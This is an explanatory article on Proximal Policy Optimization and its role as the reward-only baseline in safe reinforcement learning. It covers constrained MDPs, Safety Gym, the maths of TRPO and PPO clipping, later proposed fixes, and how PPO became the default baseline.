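# Proximal Policy Optimization as the Unconstrained Baseline in Safe Reinforcement Learning

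## Rewards, costs and the purpose of an unconstrained baseline

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a decision-making program called an agent learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical signal called reward. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) is an algorithm for training such agents. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced it at OpenAI in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* and tested it on simulated robots and Atari games. Researchers now also use PPO as a baseline in safe reinforcement learning, which studies agents that must avoid doing damage while they pursue reward. When they propose a safer algorithm, they usually also train a plain PPO agent on reward alone and compare the safer agent with it.

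### A robot, its goals and its hazards

*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) introduced Safety Gym, a suite of simulated tasks built for this kind of comparison. Its simplest robot moves on a flat floor, with one motor for turning and one for driving forwards or backwards. The robot earns reward for getting closer to a goal, marked by a green circle, and more for reaching it, after which the goal reappears somewhere else. Other circles mark hazards, which the robot can drive across, but the simulator records a cost of 1 for every time step it spends inside one. An episode lasts 1,000 steps. The simulator shuffles the layout before each episode, so the robot cannot succeed by memorising a route.

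The robot chooses actions using its policy, a neural network that takes in the current state (in practice, the sensor readings) and outputs probabilities for the possible actions. The return is the total reward over an episode. Many papers discount it by multiplying a reward t steps in the future by γᵗ, for some γ slightly below 1, so that later rewards count for less. Layouts and actions both vary at random, so researchers compare policies by their expected return, written J(π) for a policy π.

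To improve a policy, an algorithm needs to know which actions were better than usual. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, give the standard definition of this quantity, the advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

V(s) is the return the agent can expect from state s if it follows its policy, and Q(s, a) is the return it can expect if it takes action a now and follows its policy afterwards. Suppose the robot can expect 12 units of reward from where it stands, and 12.5 if it drives straight ahead. Driving ahead then has an advantage of 0.5, and training should make it more likely. If a hazard lies between the robot and the goal, the advantage is still 0.5, because the hazard does not slow the robot down and cost does not enter the calculation.

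PPO is an on-policy method, so it learns only from data that the current or most recent policy has collected. It runs the policy for a batch of steps (30,000 of the 10 million in the full training run for this robot in Safety Gym), improves the policy on that batch, and collects a new batch. This matters for safety even when an algorithm takes cost into account because, as Ray and colleagues point out, a standard method that doesn't store old experience must keep collecting unsafe experiences to learn about them.

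### The constrained problem

Let C(π) be the expected total cost per episode under policy π. The researcher chooses a cost limit d, the largest value of C(π) that counts as safe. Ray and colleagues set d = 25, which allows the robot to spend an average of 2.5% of its 1,000 steps inside hazards. The safe learning problem is then:

maximise J(π) over all policies π, subject to C(π) ≤ d

This is a constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. An ordinary Markov decision process is the usual mathematical model of a reinforcement learning task, and consists of states, actions, rewards and the probabilities of moving from one state to another. A CMDP adds one or more cost signals, each with its own limit. The framework goes back to Altman's *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999), which dealt with engineering systems where a single controller has several objectives, such as short delays,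 few losses and high throughput, and must optimise one while keeping the others within bounds. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the prevalent formalism in safe reinforcement learning.

The limit applies to the average cost over episodes, so a single episode can exceed it. A robot that touches no hazard in nine episodes and spends 200 steps inside hazards in the tenth has an average cost of 20, which meets the limit. Kushwaha and colleagues contrast this with instantaneous constraints, which must hold at every time step. An example is a limit on the torque in a robot's joints, because exceeding it once can break the hardware.

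Because a CMDP limits average cost, a policy can also meet the limit by randomising. Suppose the limit is 25 per episode, a shortcut through the hazards costs 50, and a slower detour costs nothing. A robot that takes each route half the time has an expected cost of exactly 25, so it meets the limit and collects more reward on average than a robot that always takes the detour. Altman showed that the optimal policy in a CMDP with finitely many states may have to randomise.

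### The case for keeping cost out of the reward

A simpler approach would be to subtract a penalty from the reward for each step in a hazard and run an ordinary algorithm. Ray and colleagues object that nobody can work out before training which penalty corresponds to a desired level of safety. If it is too small, the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing. They also object that a penalty that would produce a safe policy by the end of training does not ensure safety during training.

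OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), the same researchers' announcement of the suite, illustrates the problem with a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If trips pay well enough, reckless driving is profitable. A designer who sets the fine in advance has to guess what collision rate will result. In the constrained version, the designer chooses an acceptable collision rate, and the algorithm raises the fine until the car meets it.

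Later experiments support the objection about guessing. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of eight simulated robot tasks at three levels of difficulty, included a version of PPO that subtracts cost from reward. It ended training under the cost limit on seven of the eight tasks at the easiest level, three at the middle level and two at the hardest. PPO-Lagrangian, which adjusts the weight on cost during training, met the limit on seven, eight and eight tasks respectively, though its rewards were low.

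The objection about safety during training is a sound criticism of fixed penalties, but constraints help less than Ray and colleagues suggest when they write that constraints resolve both problems. They concede elsewhere in the paper that the CMDP framework does not by itself provide a way to explore safely. The framework defines which policies are acceptable, but an agent that starts out knowing nothing may go through many unacceptable policies before it finds an acceptable one.

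Ray and colleagues also argue that safety usually has a point of "enough", past which further reductions in cost bring no meaningful benefit, and that a limit expresses this where a penalty does not. They conjecture that a separate cost function may also carry over between jobs. For example, a rule against striking people applies whatever a robot is building, while a reward for assembling one product is of little use for assembling another.

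Critics reply that someone still has to write the cost function and can get it wrong as easily as a reward function, so constraints only move the problem of specifying good behaviour. Ray and colleagues answer that techniques for learning rewards from human judgements can also learn costs. That seems right, but it shows only that constraints are compatible with a solution. An agent that stays within its cost limit is safe only to the extent that the cost signal records what matters.

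### Two meanings of "constraint"

Calling PPO "unconstrained" can be confusing, because PPO is best known for limiting how much the policy changes in an update. Its predecessor, Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), solves a constrained problem at every update. It improves the policy as far as it can while keeping the KL divergence between the old and new policies, a measure of how much their action probabilities differ, below a threshold δ. This limit is meant to keep training stable. Schulman and colleagues found that repeated optimisation on the same batch of data without such a limit often led to destructively large changes. PPO serves the same purpose with less computation by using a clipped objective that removes the incentive for large changes.

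These devices limit how much the policy changes in one update, but they do not restrict where the robot drives. PPO can still learn to drive through every hazard over a series of small, stable updates.

Achiam and colleagues put both kinds of limit into one problem, which makes the difference easy to see. With πₖ as the current policy and D as a measure of the distance between policies, each update should:

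maximise J(π), subject to C(π) ≤ d and D(π, πₖ) ≤ δ

The limit d applies to what happens in the environment, and someone has to set it by deciding how much harm is tolerable, whereas δ is a step size that engineers tune to improve learning. Without the condition on C(π), the problem is ordinary trust-region learning, the family from which PPO descends. In safe reinforcement learning, "unconstrained PPO" means only that this condition on cost is absent. Schulman and colleagues also use "unconstrained" in the 2017 paper, but in a sense unrelated to safety, for a version of TRPO's problem that replaces the limit on KL divergence with a penalty.

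### What the reward-only run is for

Ray and colleagues trained PPO and TRPO agents with no information about cost to show that their tasks were not "trivially" safe. If the quickest way to the goals avoided the hazards, every competent algorithm would look safe, and the benchmark would not measure safety. The unconstrained agents earned high returns by taking unsafe actions, so reward and safety did conflict in these tasks.

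The check is worth repeating on each new task because the answer varies. In the experiments of Tomilin and colleagues, PPO finished under the cost limit on two of the eight tasks at the easiest level, on one at the middle level and on none at the hardest. Where plain PPO is already safe, another algorithm's low cost is not evidence that its safety mechanism works. Reward and cost conflict sharply in the hardest version of another task, where the robot earns reward for circling at a set radius but part of the arena is out of bounds. The PPO agent spent an entire recorded episode outside the boundary.

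A reward-only run also shows whether an agent can learn the task at all. Safety Gym includes a four-legged robot, Doggo, that has to learn to walk before it can reach anything. The constrained algorithms that Ray and colleagues tried struggled to learn safe ways of walking. The unconstrained agents learned to walk and earned high returns, so the difficulty lay in combining walking with the cost limit, not in controlling the robot. When Tomilin and colleagues gave agents camera images in place of sensor readings, no algorithm, including PPO, learned anything useful on five of their eight tasks. The constrained algorithms' failures on those tasks therefore can't be used to measure how much reward the agents gave up for safety.

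The third thing researchers look for is how much return an agent gives up for safety, which they estimate from the gap in return between PPO and a safe agent. Tomilin and colleagues recorded one episode of a goal-and-hazard task for PPO and one for CRPO, a constrained algorithm that switches to reducing cost whenever its estimated cost exceeds the limit. PPO cut straight through the hazards and reached 33 goals. CRPO drove around most of them and reached 31, about 6% fewer. One episode each is only an illustration, and Tomilin and colleagues say more generally that PPO gives a "rough sense" of the return available when an agent ignores safety. Including PPO is common even in papers concerned entirely with constrained methods. For example, *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares its new algorithm with eight constrained methods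 and plain PPO.

### Why the best unconstrained return cannot be lower

The idea of a price of safety rests on the fact that a safety constraint cannot raise the highest achievable return. Let Π be the set of all policies the agent could follow, and let Π_safe be the subset with C(π) ≤ d. Let U be the highest expected return in Π and B the highest in Π_safe. The policy that achieves B is also in Π, so U ≥ B.

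As an invented example, suppose the robot has three policies to choose from: drive straight through the hazards (return 30, cost 60), take a detour (return 26, cost 10) or stay put (return 0, cost 0). With no cost limit, the best return is 30. With d = 25, the best allowed policy is the detour, so the limit reduces the best return by 4. With d = 5, only staying put is allowed, and the reduction is 30. With d = 60, all three policies are allowed and no return is lost. Lowering d can remove policies from the safe set but never add any, so the loss in return never shrinks as d falls.

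The argument holds only if the constrained and unconstrained problems share the same environment, definition of return and set of policies (the same neural network architecture, for instance). It also applies only to the best possible policies, which training does not reliably find. PPO improves a policy gradually from limited samples, and the result depends on its settings and on chance. Tomilin and colleagues found that changing one setting of the PPO update, unrelated to safety, raised the reward of three constrained algorithms on a block-pushing task from between 25 and 34 to about 81. Before the change, those agents were far below the best return available to them, and an unconstrained agent can also fall short in this way.

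So suppose that the trained PPO agent falls short of U by an amount p, and that a trained agent which respects the cost limit falls short of B by an amount q. The gap that an experimenter measures is:

(U − p) − (B − q) = (U − B) + (q − p)

Let U and B be the best rewards achievable without and with the safety constraint, and let p and q be the amounts by which PPO and the constrained agent fall short of them. The reward lost to safety is U − B, but the measured gap between the two agents is U − B + q − p. This gap overstates the loss if the constrained agent is harder to train, so that q exceeds p, and understates it if PPO has trained badly, so that p exceeds q. When p exceeds q by more than U − B, the gap is negative and the safe agent earns more than the unconstrained one, as has happened in published comparisons.

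## How PPO's clipped objective works

PPO is a policy gradient method. It estimates how expected return would change with each weight in the policy network, then adjusts the weights to increase expected return. Older policy gradient methods take one such step per batch of data, while PPO takes many. The clipped objective is designed to make reusing each batch workable.

### The policy gradient

Write θ for the network's weights and π_θ for the policy they produce. Expected return depends on θ, but an algorithm can't differentiate through the environment to find out how, because it does not know the environment's rules. Policy gradient methods get around this with an identity that *Variance Reduction for Policy Gradient with Action-Dependent Factorized Baselines* (2018) derives in a few lines. If a random outcome x has probability p_θ(x) and score f(x), then:

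∇ E[f(x)] = E[f(x) ∇ log p_θ(x)]

Here ∇ means the derivatives with respect to θ, and the identity follows from ∇p = p ∇ log p. The right-hand side needs only sampled outcomes, their scores and the derivative of a log-probability, which any neural network library can compute. For an agent choosing actions, the estimate becomes:

g = average over the batch of Â(s, a) ∇ log π_θ(a|s)

Â is an estimate of the advantage. A step along g makes actions with positive advantage more likely and actions with negative advantage less likely.

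The score could also be the plain return that followed the action. Subtracting V(s) from that return makes the gradient estimate less noisy without changing its average. *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation and Action-Dependent Baselines* (2017) shows that any subtracted quantity that depends only on the state cancels out on average, because the action probabilities in a state sum to 1. Suppose a robot is equally likely to drive straight, with an expected return of 12.5, or to turn, with an expected return of 11.5. With plain returns, every sampled action gets a large upward push, and the useful information is in the small difference between the pushes. Subtracting V(s), which is 12 here, leaves pushes of +0.5 and −0.5.

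### Why reusing a batch is destructive

Simulator steps take a lot of compute, and using thousands of them for one small change to the policy is inefficient, so it would help to take several gradient steps on the same batch. However, g is an average over actions chosen by the current policy, and after the first gradient step, the actions in the batch are those of an earlier policy.

An implementation usually obtains g by differentiating the average of Â log π_θ(a|s). If an action has a negative advantage, this quantity grows without limit as the action's probability approaches zero, so repeated maximisation keeps pushing the probability down. The advantage is only an estimate, so a few unlucky episodes can be enough to eliminate a good action.

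Part of the problem has a simple correction, which is to weight each sample by the probability ratio:

r(θ) = π_θ(a|s) / π_old(a|s)

π_old is the policy that collected the batch. If it chose an action 20% of the time and the new policy would choose it 30% of the time, the ratio is 1.5, and each sample of that action counts one and a half times. The average of r(θ)Â is a "surrogate" objective, a stand-in for the return that an algorithm can compute without running the new policy. At r = 1 its gradient is exactly g.

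The ratio corrects for changes in how often the policy takes each action in the states in the batch, but not for changes in which states it visits. For example, a robot that starts driving faster will reach corners at speeds the old policy never tried, and the batch has no data on what happens then.

### TRPO's surrogate and its KL limit

How far can the policy move before the surrogate becomes unreliable? Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, started from an exact formula for the return of a new policy π′:

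J(π′) = J(π) + Σₛ ρ_π′(s) Σₐ π′(a|s) A_π(s, a)

ρ_π′(s) measures how often π′ visits state s, with later visits discounted. Nobody knows these frequencies before running π′, so TRPO replaces them with those of the old policy. The result, L(π′), has the same value and gradient as the true return when π′ = π. A small enough step that improves L therefore improves the return, but this does not show how small is small enough. Their main theorem does:

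J(π′) ≥ L(π′) − C × (largest KL divergence in any state), with C = 4Mγ/(1 − γ)²

M is the largest absolute advantage. When π′ = π, the right-hand side equals J(π), so maximising it can never make the policy worse if the advantages are exact.

The trouble is the size of C. With γ = 0.99, it is 39,600 times M, and a penalty that large permits only minute steps. TRPO therefore drops the penalty and sets a limit instead, and it averages the KL divergence over states because nobody can check every state:

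maximise the average of r(θ)Â, subject to average KL(π_old, π_θ) ≤ δ

Schulman, Levine and colleagues used δ = 0.01 in all their experiments. The theorem no longer covers this version of TRPO, which is justified mostly by its experimental results. A comparison algorithm with a fixed penalty coefficient failed to learn hopping or walking gaits that moved forwards, while TRPO learned both.

To solve this problem, TRPO approximates the objective with a linear function and the KL divergence with a quadratic. The quadratic's curvature is a matrix F with one row and one column per network weight. The best direction is v = F⁻¹g, where g is the gradient of the objective. Even the small network in TRPO's Atari experiments had 33,500 weights, so F would have had over a billion entries. TRPO avoids storing F by using the conjugate gradient method, which needs only products of F with vectors. It then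 starts from a step size of √(2δ / vᵀFv), as *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes, and shortens the step until the actual KL divergence is within the limit δ.

Descriptions of TRPO call this "second-order optimisation". It is complicated, and Schulman and colleagues noted in the 2017 PPO paper that TRPO does not work with some common network designs, such as those that use dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, or those in which the policy and value function share weights. They wanted to match TRPO's reliability using ordinary gradient steps.

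### The clipped objective and four worked cases

PPO drops the KL limit and changes the surrogate itself. For each sample, it maximises:

min( r Â, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Â )

The clip function leaves r unchanged when it is between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, and otherwise replaces it with the nearest endpoint. With the usual ε = 0.2, the range is 0.8 to 1.2. The following cases show the effect of the minimum when r is outside this range.

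| Advantage | Ratio | Unclipped term | Clipped term | Objective | Effect of the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 2.4 | none |
| +2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 1.0 | raises the ratio |
| −2 | 1.5 | −3.0 | −2.4 | −3.0 | lowers the ratio |
| −2 | 0.5 | −1.0 | −1.6 | −1.6 | none |

With an advantage of +2 and a ratio of 1.5, the policy has already made a good action much more likely. The minimum is the clipped term, 1.2 × 2 = 2.4, which stays the same if the ratio changes to 1.4 or 1.6, so its gradient is zero. With an advantage of −2 and a ratio of 0.5, the policy has already made a bad action much less likely. The minimum is again the clipped term, 0.8 × (−2) = −1.6, which is also constant. In both cases, the ratio has passed the clipping limit in the direction that improves the unclipped objective, so the sample no longer contributes to the update.

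In the other two rows, the policy has halved the probability of a good action or raised that of a bad one by half, perhaps as a side effect of changes meant for other states. The minimum selects the unclipped term, which has a nonzero gradient that pushes the ratio back towards 1.

The minimum allows PPO to correct updates that made a good action less likely. If PPO used the clipped term alone, a good action whose ratio had dropped to 0.5 would have the constant value 1.6 and no gradient, so the sample could not help raise the action's probability again. Wang, He and colleagues (2019) tested this version on simulated robots in *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization*, and it failed on every task.

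At the start of each update, the new and old policies are identical, so every ratio is 1 and clipping has no effect. The first gradient step on a batch is therefore an ordinary policy gradient step, and clipping would make no difference to an algorithm that took only one step per batch before collecting new data.

Because of the minimum, the clipped objective is never larger than the unclipped surrogate, and Schulman and colleagues describe it as a pessimistic estimate of the policy's performance. It is pessimistic only relative to the surrogate. *PPO in the Fisher-Rao geometry* (2025) notes that the clipped objective is not a lower bound on the true improvement in return, so raising it does not guarantee a better policy. TRPO's theorem does provide such a bound, but it requires the enormous penalty.

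### The training loop

PPO collects each batch by running several copies of the agent, called actors, in parallel for a fixed number of steps. It then estimates an advantage for every step in the batch before updating the policy.

The advantages come from a value network, which predicts V(s), and a method called generalised advantage estimation. For each step it computes how much better things went than the value network predicted:

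eₜ = rewardₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

If the network predicted 12, and the robot received a reward of 0.3 and reached a state with a predicted value of 12.5, then with γ = 0.99 the error is 0.3 + 12.375 − 12 = 0.675. The advantage estimate adds up the errors from this step onwards with shrinking weights:

Âₜ = eₜ + (γλ)eₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²eₜ₊₂ + …

The setting λ, between 0 and 1, determines how much the estimate relies on the value network. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (2015) analyses the two extremes. At λ = 0, the estimate uses only the first error, so it has little noise but includes any mistake in the value network. At λ = 1, the intermediate predictions cancel, leaving the rewards actually received minus V(sₜ). This estimate is correct on average even if the value network is poor, but it is noisy because it includes the randomness of every later step.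 PPO usually uses λ = 0.95 as a compromise between noise and reliance on the value network. With this λ and γ = 0.99, an error ten steps later has a weight of about 0.54, and one fifty steps later about 0.05.

The value network learns at the same time, by reducing the squared difference between its predictions and a target computed from the batch. PPO can also add an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for keeping its choices random so that it does not settle on one behaviour too early. The full objective is:

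clipped objective − c₁ × value loss + c₂ × entropy

Schulman and colleagues set c₁ to 1 and c₂ to 0.01 in their Atari experiments. For the simulated robots, they used no entropy bonus, and c₁ was irrelevant because the policy and value networks were separate.

The optimiser then makes several passes, or epochs, through the batch, taking one gradient step for each small random portion (minibatch). The robot experiments used batches of 2,048 steps, minibatches of 64 and 10 epochs, or 320 gradient steps per batch. Over a million environment steps, that is about 156,000 gradient steps, compared with 488 for a method that takes one per batch. The Atari settings were more conservative. Eight actors collected 128 steps each, and three epochs with minibatches of 256 gave 12 gradient steps per batch. In these experiments, the clip range started at 0.1 and shrank to zero during training.

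### The KL-penalty variant and the 2017 comparison

The PPO paper also proposed a version without clipping, which subtracts a penalty from the surrogate:

average of r(θ)Â − β × KL(π_old, π_θ)

A fixed β is hard to choose because the right value differs between tasks and changes during training. The adaptive version sets a target for the KL divergence and measures the divergence after each update. β doubles if the divergence is more than 1.5 times the target and halves if it is less than the target divided by 1.5. Single updates can still overshoot the target, but Schulman and colleagues found that this was rare and that β adjusted quickly.

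"Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms" compared the clipped objective with alternatives on seven simulated robot tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, with three random seeds per task and one million steps per run. The policy was a network with two hidden layers of 64 units. Each run's score was its average reward over the last 100 episodes, rescaled so that a random policy scored 0 and the best result on that task scored 1. Each objective's overall score was the average over its 21 runs.

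| Objective | Settings | Average scores |
|---|---|---|
| Clipping | ε = 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.76, 0.82, 0.70 |
| Adaptive KL penalty | target = 0.003, 0.01, 0.03 | 0.68, 0.74, 0.71 |
| Fixed KL penalty | β = 0.3, 1, 3, 10 | 0.62, 0.71, 0.72, 0.69 |
| No clipping or penalty | none | −0.39 |

The clearest result is that the surrogate objective fails without clipping or a penalty. Its average score is below zero because training on one task, HalfCheetah, left the agent far worse than a random policy. Every clipped or penalized version avoided this. The evidence for clipping over a penalty is weaker. The best clipping setting beat the best adaptive penalty by 0.08, with three seeds per task and no error estimates, and clipping at 0.3 scored below both the best adaptive penalty and the best fixed one.

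*KLip-PPO* (Colletti and Holzinger, 2026) repeated the comparison with five seeds on five MuJoCo tasks and found that clipping's advantage depends on the robot. The objectives performed about equally well on HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d. On Ant, a four-legged robot, clipping reached a return of 2,193, against 159 for the adaptive penalty and 16 for the fixed one. On Humanoid, the returns were 660, 553 and 342, in the same order. The paper also cites earlier work in which KL penalties matched or beat clipping outside the standard MuJoCo setting.

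Colletti and Holzinger explain clipping as a KL penalty with a separate coefficient for each sample. The coefficient is zero for most samples and −rÂ for those where the clip has removed the gradient. In the case with advantage +2 and ratio 1.5, it is −3. The penalty changes the effective advantage by −3/1.5 = −2, which cancels the original +2. A single β can't do this, because a value large enough to restrain the few samples whose ratios are moving far from 1 also restrains all the others. When Colletti and Holzinger trained agents with the per-sample penalty, they got the same returns as with clipping on every task.

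### What clipping leaves unbounded

Clipping removes a sample's contribution to the gradient once its probability ratio passes the clip limit in the direction that would increase the objective. The ratio can still move further for other reasons, so clipping does not guarantee that it stays between 0.8 and 1.2 or that the new policy stays close to the old one, though descriptions of PPO often say it does.

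The ratio can keep rising after it passes the clipping limit, mainly because all samples share one network. Suppose a batch contains a hundred similar states in which driving straight worked well, and the ratio has passed 1.2 in ten of them. Those ten samples have zero gradient, but the other ninety still push the network towards driving straight. Because the states are similar, this also raises the probability of driving straight in the ten. Optimisers with momentum add to the effect, since they continue partly in the direction of earlier steps.

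Wang and colleagues proved that a ratio already outside the clipping range moves further out whenever the gradient of the whole batch points the same way as that sample's gradient. In a count over a million samples, this condition held for 25% to 45% of them, depending on the task. On Hopper, Reacher and Walker2d, more than 30% of ratios were outside the range at the end of an update. On every task, the largest ratios exceeded 4, compared with a nominal maximum of 1.2.

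Even keeping the ratio in range would not limit the KL divergence, because the ratio covers only the action the agent took. Suppose the old policy turns left, drives straight or turns right with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the batch contains a left turn from this state. An update changes the probabilities to 0.5, 0.4999 and 0.0001. The ratio for the left turn is exactly 1, so clipping has no effect, yet the policy has almost stopped turning right. The KL divergence is about 1.37, more than a hundred times TRPO's limit of 0.01. As the last probability approaches zero, the divergence grows without bound, and Wang and colleagues proved that the same can happen with continuous actions. *Entropy Ratio Clipping as a Soft Global Constraint for Stable Reinforcement Learning (2025)* makes the same criticism, that clipping does not constrain the probabilities of actions missing from the sample.

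Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Policy Optimization*, reply that this is an extreme case involving a single sample. In a large batch, right turns from similar states would also appear, and their ratios would be close to zero. They show that the average of |r − 1| over all actions is exactly twice the total variation distance, another standard measure of how much two policies differ. Limiting the ratios across a large batch would therefore limit how far the policy moves. This is a fair argument for controlling the ratio, but not for clipping, which fails to control it.

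Clipping still has a large effect. When Wang and colleagues widened the range to ε = 0.6 or removed the clip, ratios and KL divergences rose sharply and performance collapsed on all their tasks. However, Colletti and Holzinger cite experiments by Engstrom and colleagues in which code details, such as reward scaling, explained most of PPO's gain over TRPO and clipping was not essential. These findings can both be true of the implementations tested. A typical PPO program also limits updates with small learning rates and, in many versions, a rule that ends an update early once the measured KL divergence passes a target. The effect of clipping probably depends on how strongly these other restraints limit the update.

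### Proposed fixes

A zero gradient stops a sample from pushing its ratio further out, but it doesn't bring the ratio back. Tan, Toledo and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization*, note that an update can therefore move the ratio arbitrarily far past the clipping boundary, and the ratio may never return. Several fixes replace the flat part of the objective with a slope that pushes the ratio back towards the boundary.

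Wang and colleagues called their version a rollback. With ε = 0.2 and a rollback strength of 0.3, a sample with advantage +2 and ratio 1.5 contributes 2.22 to the objective instead of 2.4, so reducing the ratio to 1.2 increases the objective. Their full method, Truly PPO, also tests the KL divergence in the state instead of the ratio, and applies a penalty only when the divergence exceeds a threshold. Over ten seeds, its average reward was about 15% higher than PPO's on Hopper and 25% higher on Walker2d, but slightly lower on Swimmer.

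Simple Policy Optimization (SPO) removes the clip and the minimum and uses one smooth curve for every sample:

r Â − (|Â| / 2ε)(r − 1)²

SPO's objective peaks at r = 1.2 for a positive advantage and r = 0.8 for a negative one, the same boundaries PPO uses. For an advantage of +2 and a ratio of 1.5, its slope is 2 − 10 × 0.5 = −3, which pushes the ratio down, whereas PPO's slope is zero. At a ratio of 0.5, SPO's slope is +7 and PPO's is +2, so SPO also corrects harmful moves more strongly.

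Xie and colleagues compared PPO and SPO on six MuJoCo tasks, recording the largest average value of |r − 1| in any batch. With three-layer policy networks, PPO's deviation stayed below 0.23 on four tasks but reached 2,547 and 3,690 on the other two. PPO still had a higher return than SPO on three of the six. With seven layers, PPO's deviation was above 100 on every task and its return fell on all of them, in one case from 5,323 to 1,003. SPO's deviation stayed below 0.2, and its return was higher than PPO's on every task. They changed the number of layers without retuning anything else, so a smaller learning rate might have kept some of the PPO runs stable. Even so, the comparison suggests that PPO's stability depends partly on the small networks researchers usually train it with.

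Other proposals keep the basic shape of the objective and target particular failures. PPO clips only ratios that have moved too far in the recommended direction, so *Directional-Clamp PPO* (2025) adds a mechanism to reduce moves in the harmful direction. *Bounded Ratio Reinforcement Learning* (2026) penalises samples beyond the boundary where PPO's gradient is zero. *Ratio-Variance Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that clipping discards the information in samples whose gradient it sets to zero, and penalises the variance of the ratios across the batch instead.

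A small ε makes the direction of a PPO update more reliable, but it also makes the update smaller. Tan and colleagues control the size separately by running an ordinary PPO update and then multiplying the total change in weights by a constant. Tuning this one extra constant improved results by 5–10% on two of three groups of tasks, compared with a PPO baseline they had tuned extensively.

Other researchers question whether the probability ratio is the right measure of how much a policy has changed. If an action's probability rises from 0.001 to 0.003, the ratio is 3 and clipping applies, although the policy has hardly changed. A rise from 0.5 to 0.59 is 45 times as large, but clipping does not apply because the ratio is only 1.18. Wang and colleagues had warned that clipping the ratio makes it hard for a policy to recover if it initially gives the best action a low probability.

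The problem is more serious for language models, which choose among many possible words, most of them improbable. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore keeps PPO's rule of blocking only updates that move further from the old policy, but decides when to block by estimating how far the whole distribution has shifted. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) applies an SPO-style curve to language models. *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (2026) combines the two ideas, using a smooth penalty whose boundary is a fixed change in probability rather than a fixed ratio.

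Tan and colleagues point out that the clipped objective fits a general framework called mirror learning, which guarantees steady improvement. Those guarantees apply to an exact solution of each update's problem, which a few hundred noisy gradient steps may not find. *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping* (2026) studies the steps themselves, but it has to assume that the KL divergence stays within a budget at every step. In that analysis, the KL limit keeps most ratios close to 1 and helps control the bias that clipping introduces.

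## Why PPO became the default baseline

PPO has weaker theoretical guarantees than TRPO, but it became the more common starting point for new work, largely because it did well in its first tests and was easy to implement. Researchers in safe reinforcement learning later had another reason to use it, since building several constrained methods on the same algorithm let them compare the methods more fairly.

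### The 2017 results against other algorithms

Schulman and colleagues compared clipped PPO with five other algorithms on simulated robots, training each for one million steps per task. The other five were TRPO, a plain policy gradient method with an adaptive step size, advantage actor-critic (A2C), A2C with a trust region, and the cross-entropy method, which samples many policies at random and searches around the best ones. PPO outperformed all of them on almost every task.

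The comparison was reasonably fair to the algorithms it included, since the researchers didn't tune only PPO but the other algorithms too. However, it left out off-policy algorithms, which can learn from data collected by much older policies. One of these, deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), was already two years old and designed for this kind of task.

On Atari games, PPO did face a rival that reuses old data. Actor-critic with experience replay (ACER) stores past experience in a "replay buffer", trains on it repeatedly, and corrects for the fact that earlier policies collected it. Schulman and colleagues ran PPO, ACER and A2C three times on each of 49 games and counted which algorithm had the highest average reward:

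| Measure | PPO | ACER | A2C | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward over all of training | 30 | 18 | 1 | 0 |
| Average reward over the last 100 episodes | 19 | 28 | 1 | 1 |

PPO usually did better than ACER on average performance over all of training, which favours algorithms that learn quickly, but ACER more often finished ahead. Final performance matters more for a safety baseline, and PPO came second on that measure in 2017, although the number of wins doesn't show how large the margins were.

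When it announced PPO, OpenAI described ACER as only marginally better on Atari and far more complicated, because ACER needs a replay buffer and extra code for off-policy corrections. OpenAI also said that PPO had become its default reinforcement learning algorithm because of "its ease of use and good performance". It released implementations of PPO and TRPO that ran on many processors in parallel, then added a version of PPO for graphics processors (GPUs) that trained about three times as fast on Atari.

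### How PPO entered safe reinforcement learning

Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), the first widely used deep learning method for constrained problems, built on TRPO's trust region. Achiam and colleagues published it in May 2017, two months before the PPO paper. They chose trust regions because these had produced the best results in deep reinforcement learning at the time and usually improved the policy steadily. The theory behind trust regions also let them bound how far one update could push expected cost above its limit. PPO's clipping provides no such bound, so TRPO would have been a sensible choice even if PPO had been available.

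*Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (Chow, Nachum and colleagues, 2019) used PPO as an unconstrained reference for new safe algorithms tested on simulated robots. One robot had to run without exceeding a speed limit, another had to circle without leaving a safe zone, and others had to collect objects while avoiding bombs. Chow and colleagues made PPO and DDPG versions of each safe algorithm and compared them with plain PPO and plain DDPG, both of which broke the safety limits.

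Their PPO used an adaptive KL penalty instead of clipping. They also rebuilt CPO on top of PPO to make it easier to compare with their own methods. This avoided TRPO's line search (the repeated shortening of each step) and reduced the computation CPO required, but it also meant that the algorithm they tested was not quite the one Achiam and colleagues had proposed.

In November 2019, OpenAI released the Safety Gym benchmark together with code for PPO, TRPO, a Lagrangian version of each, and CPO. Anyone testing a new method on Safety Gym could therefore get an unconstrained PPO run with little extra work. OpenAI had also developed PPO and already used it as its default, which probably mattered too.

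Ji, Zhou and colleagues (2023) complained in *OmniSafe* that nobody had maintained that code and that it relied on an obsolete version of TensorFlow, a machine learning library. They replaced it with a library of several dozen algorithms, including five ways of handling cost, each with a PPO and a TRPO version. The library also covers off-policy methods, methods that learn a model of the environment, and offline methods, which learn from a fixed dataset.

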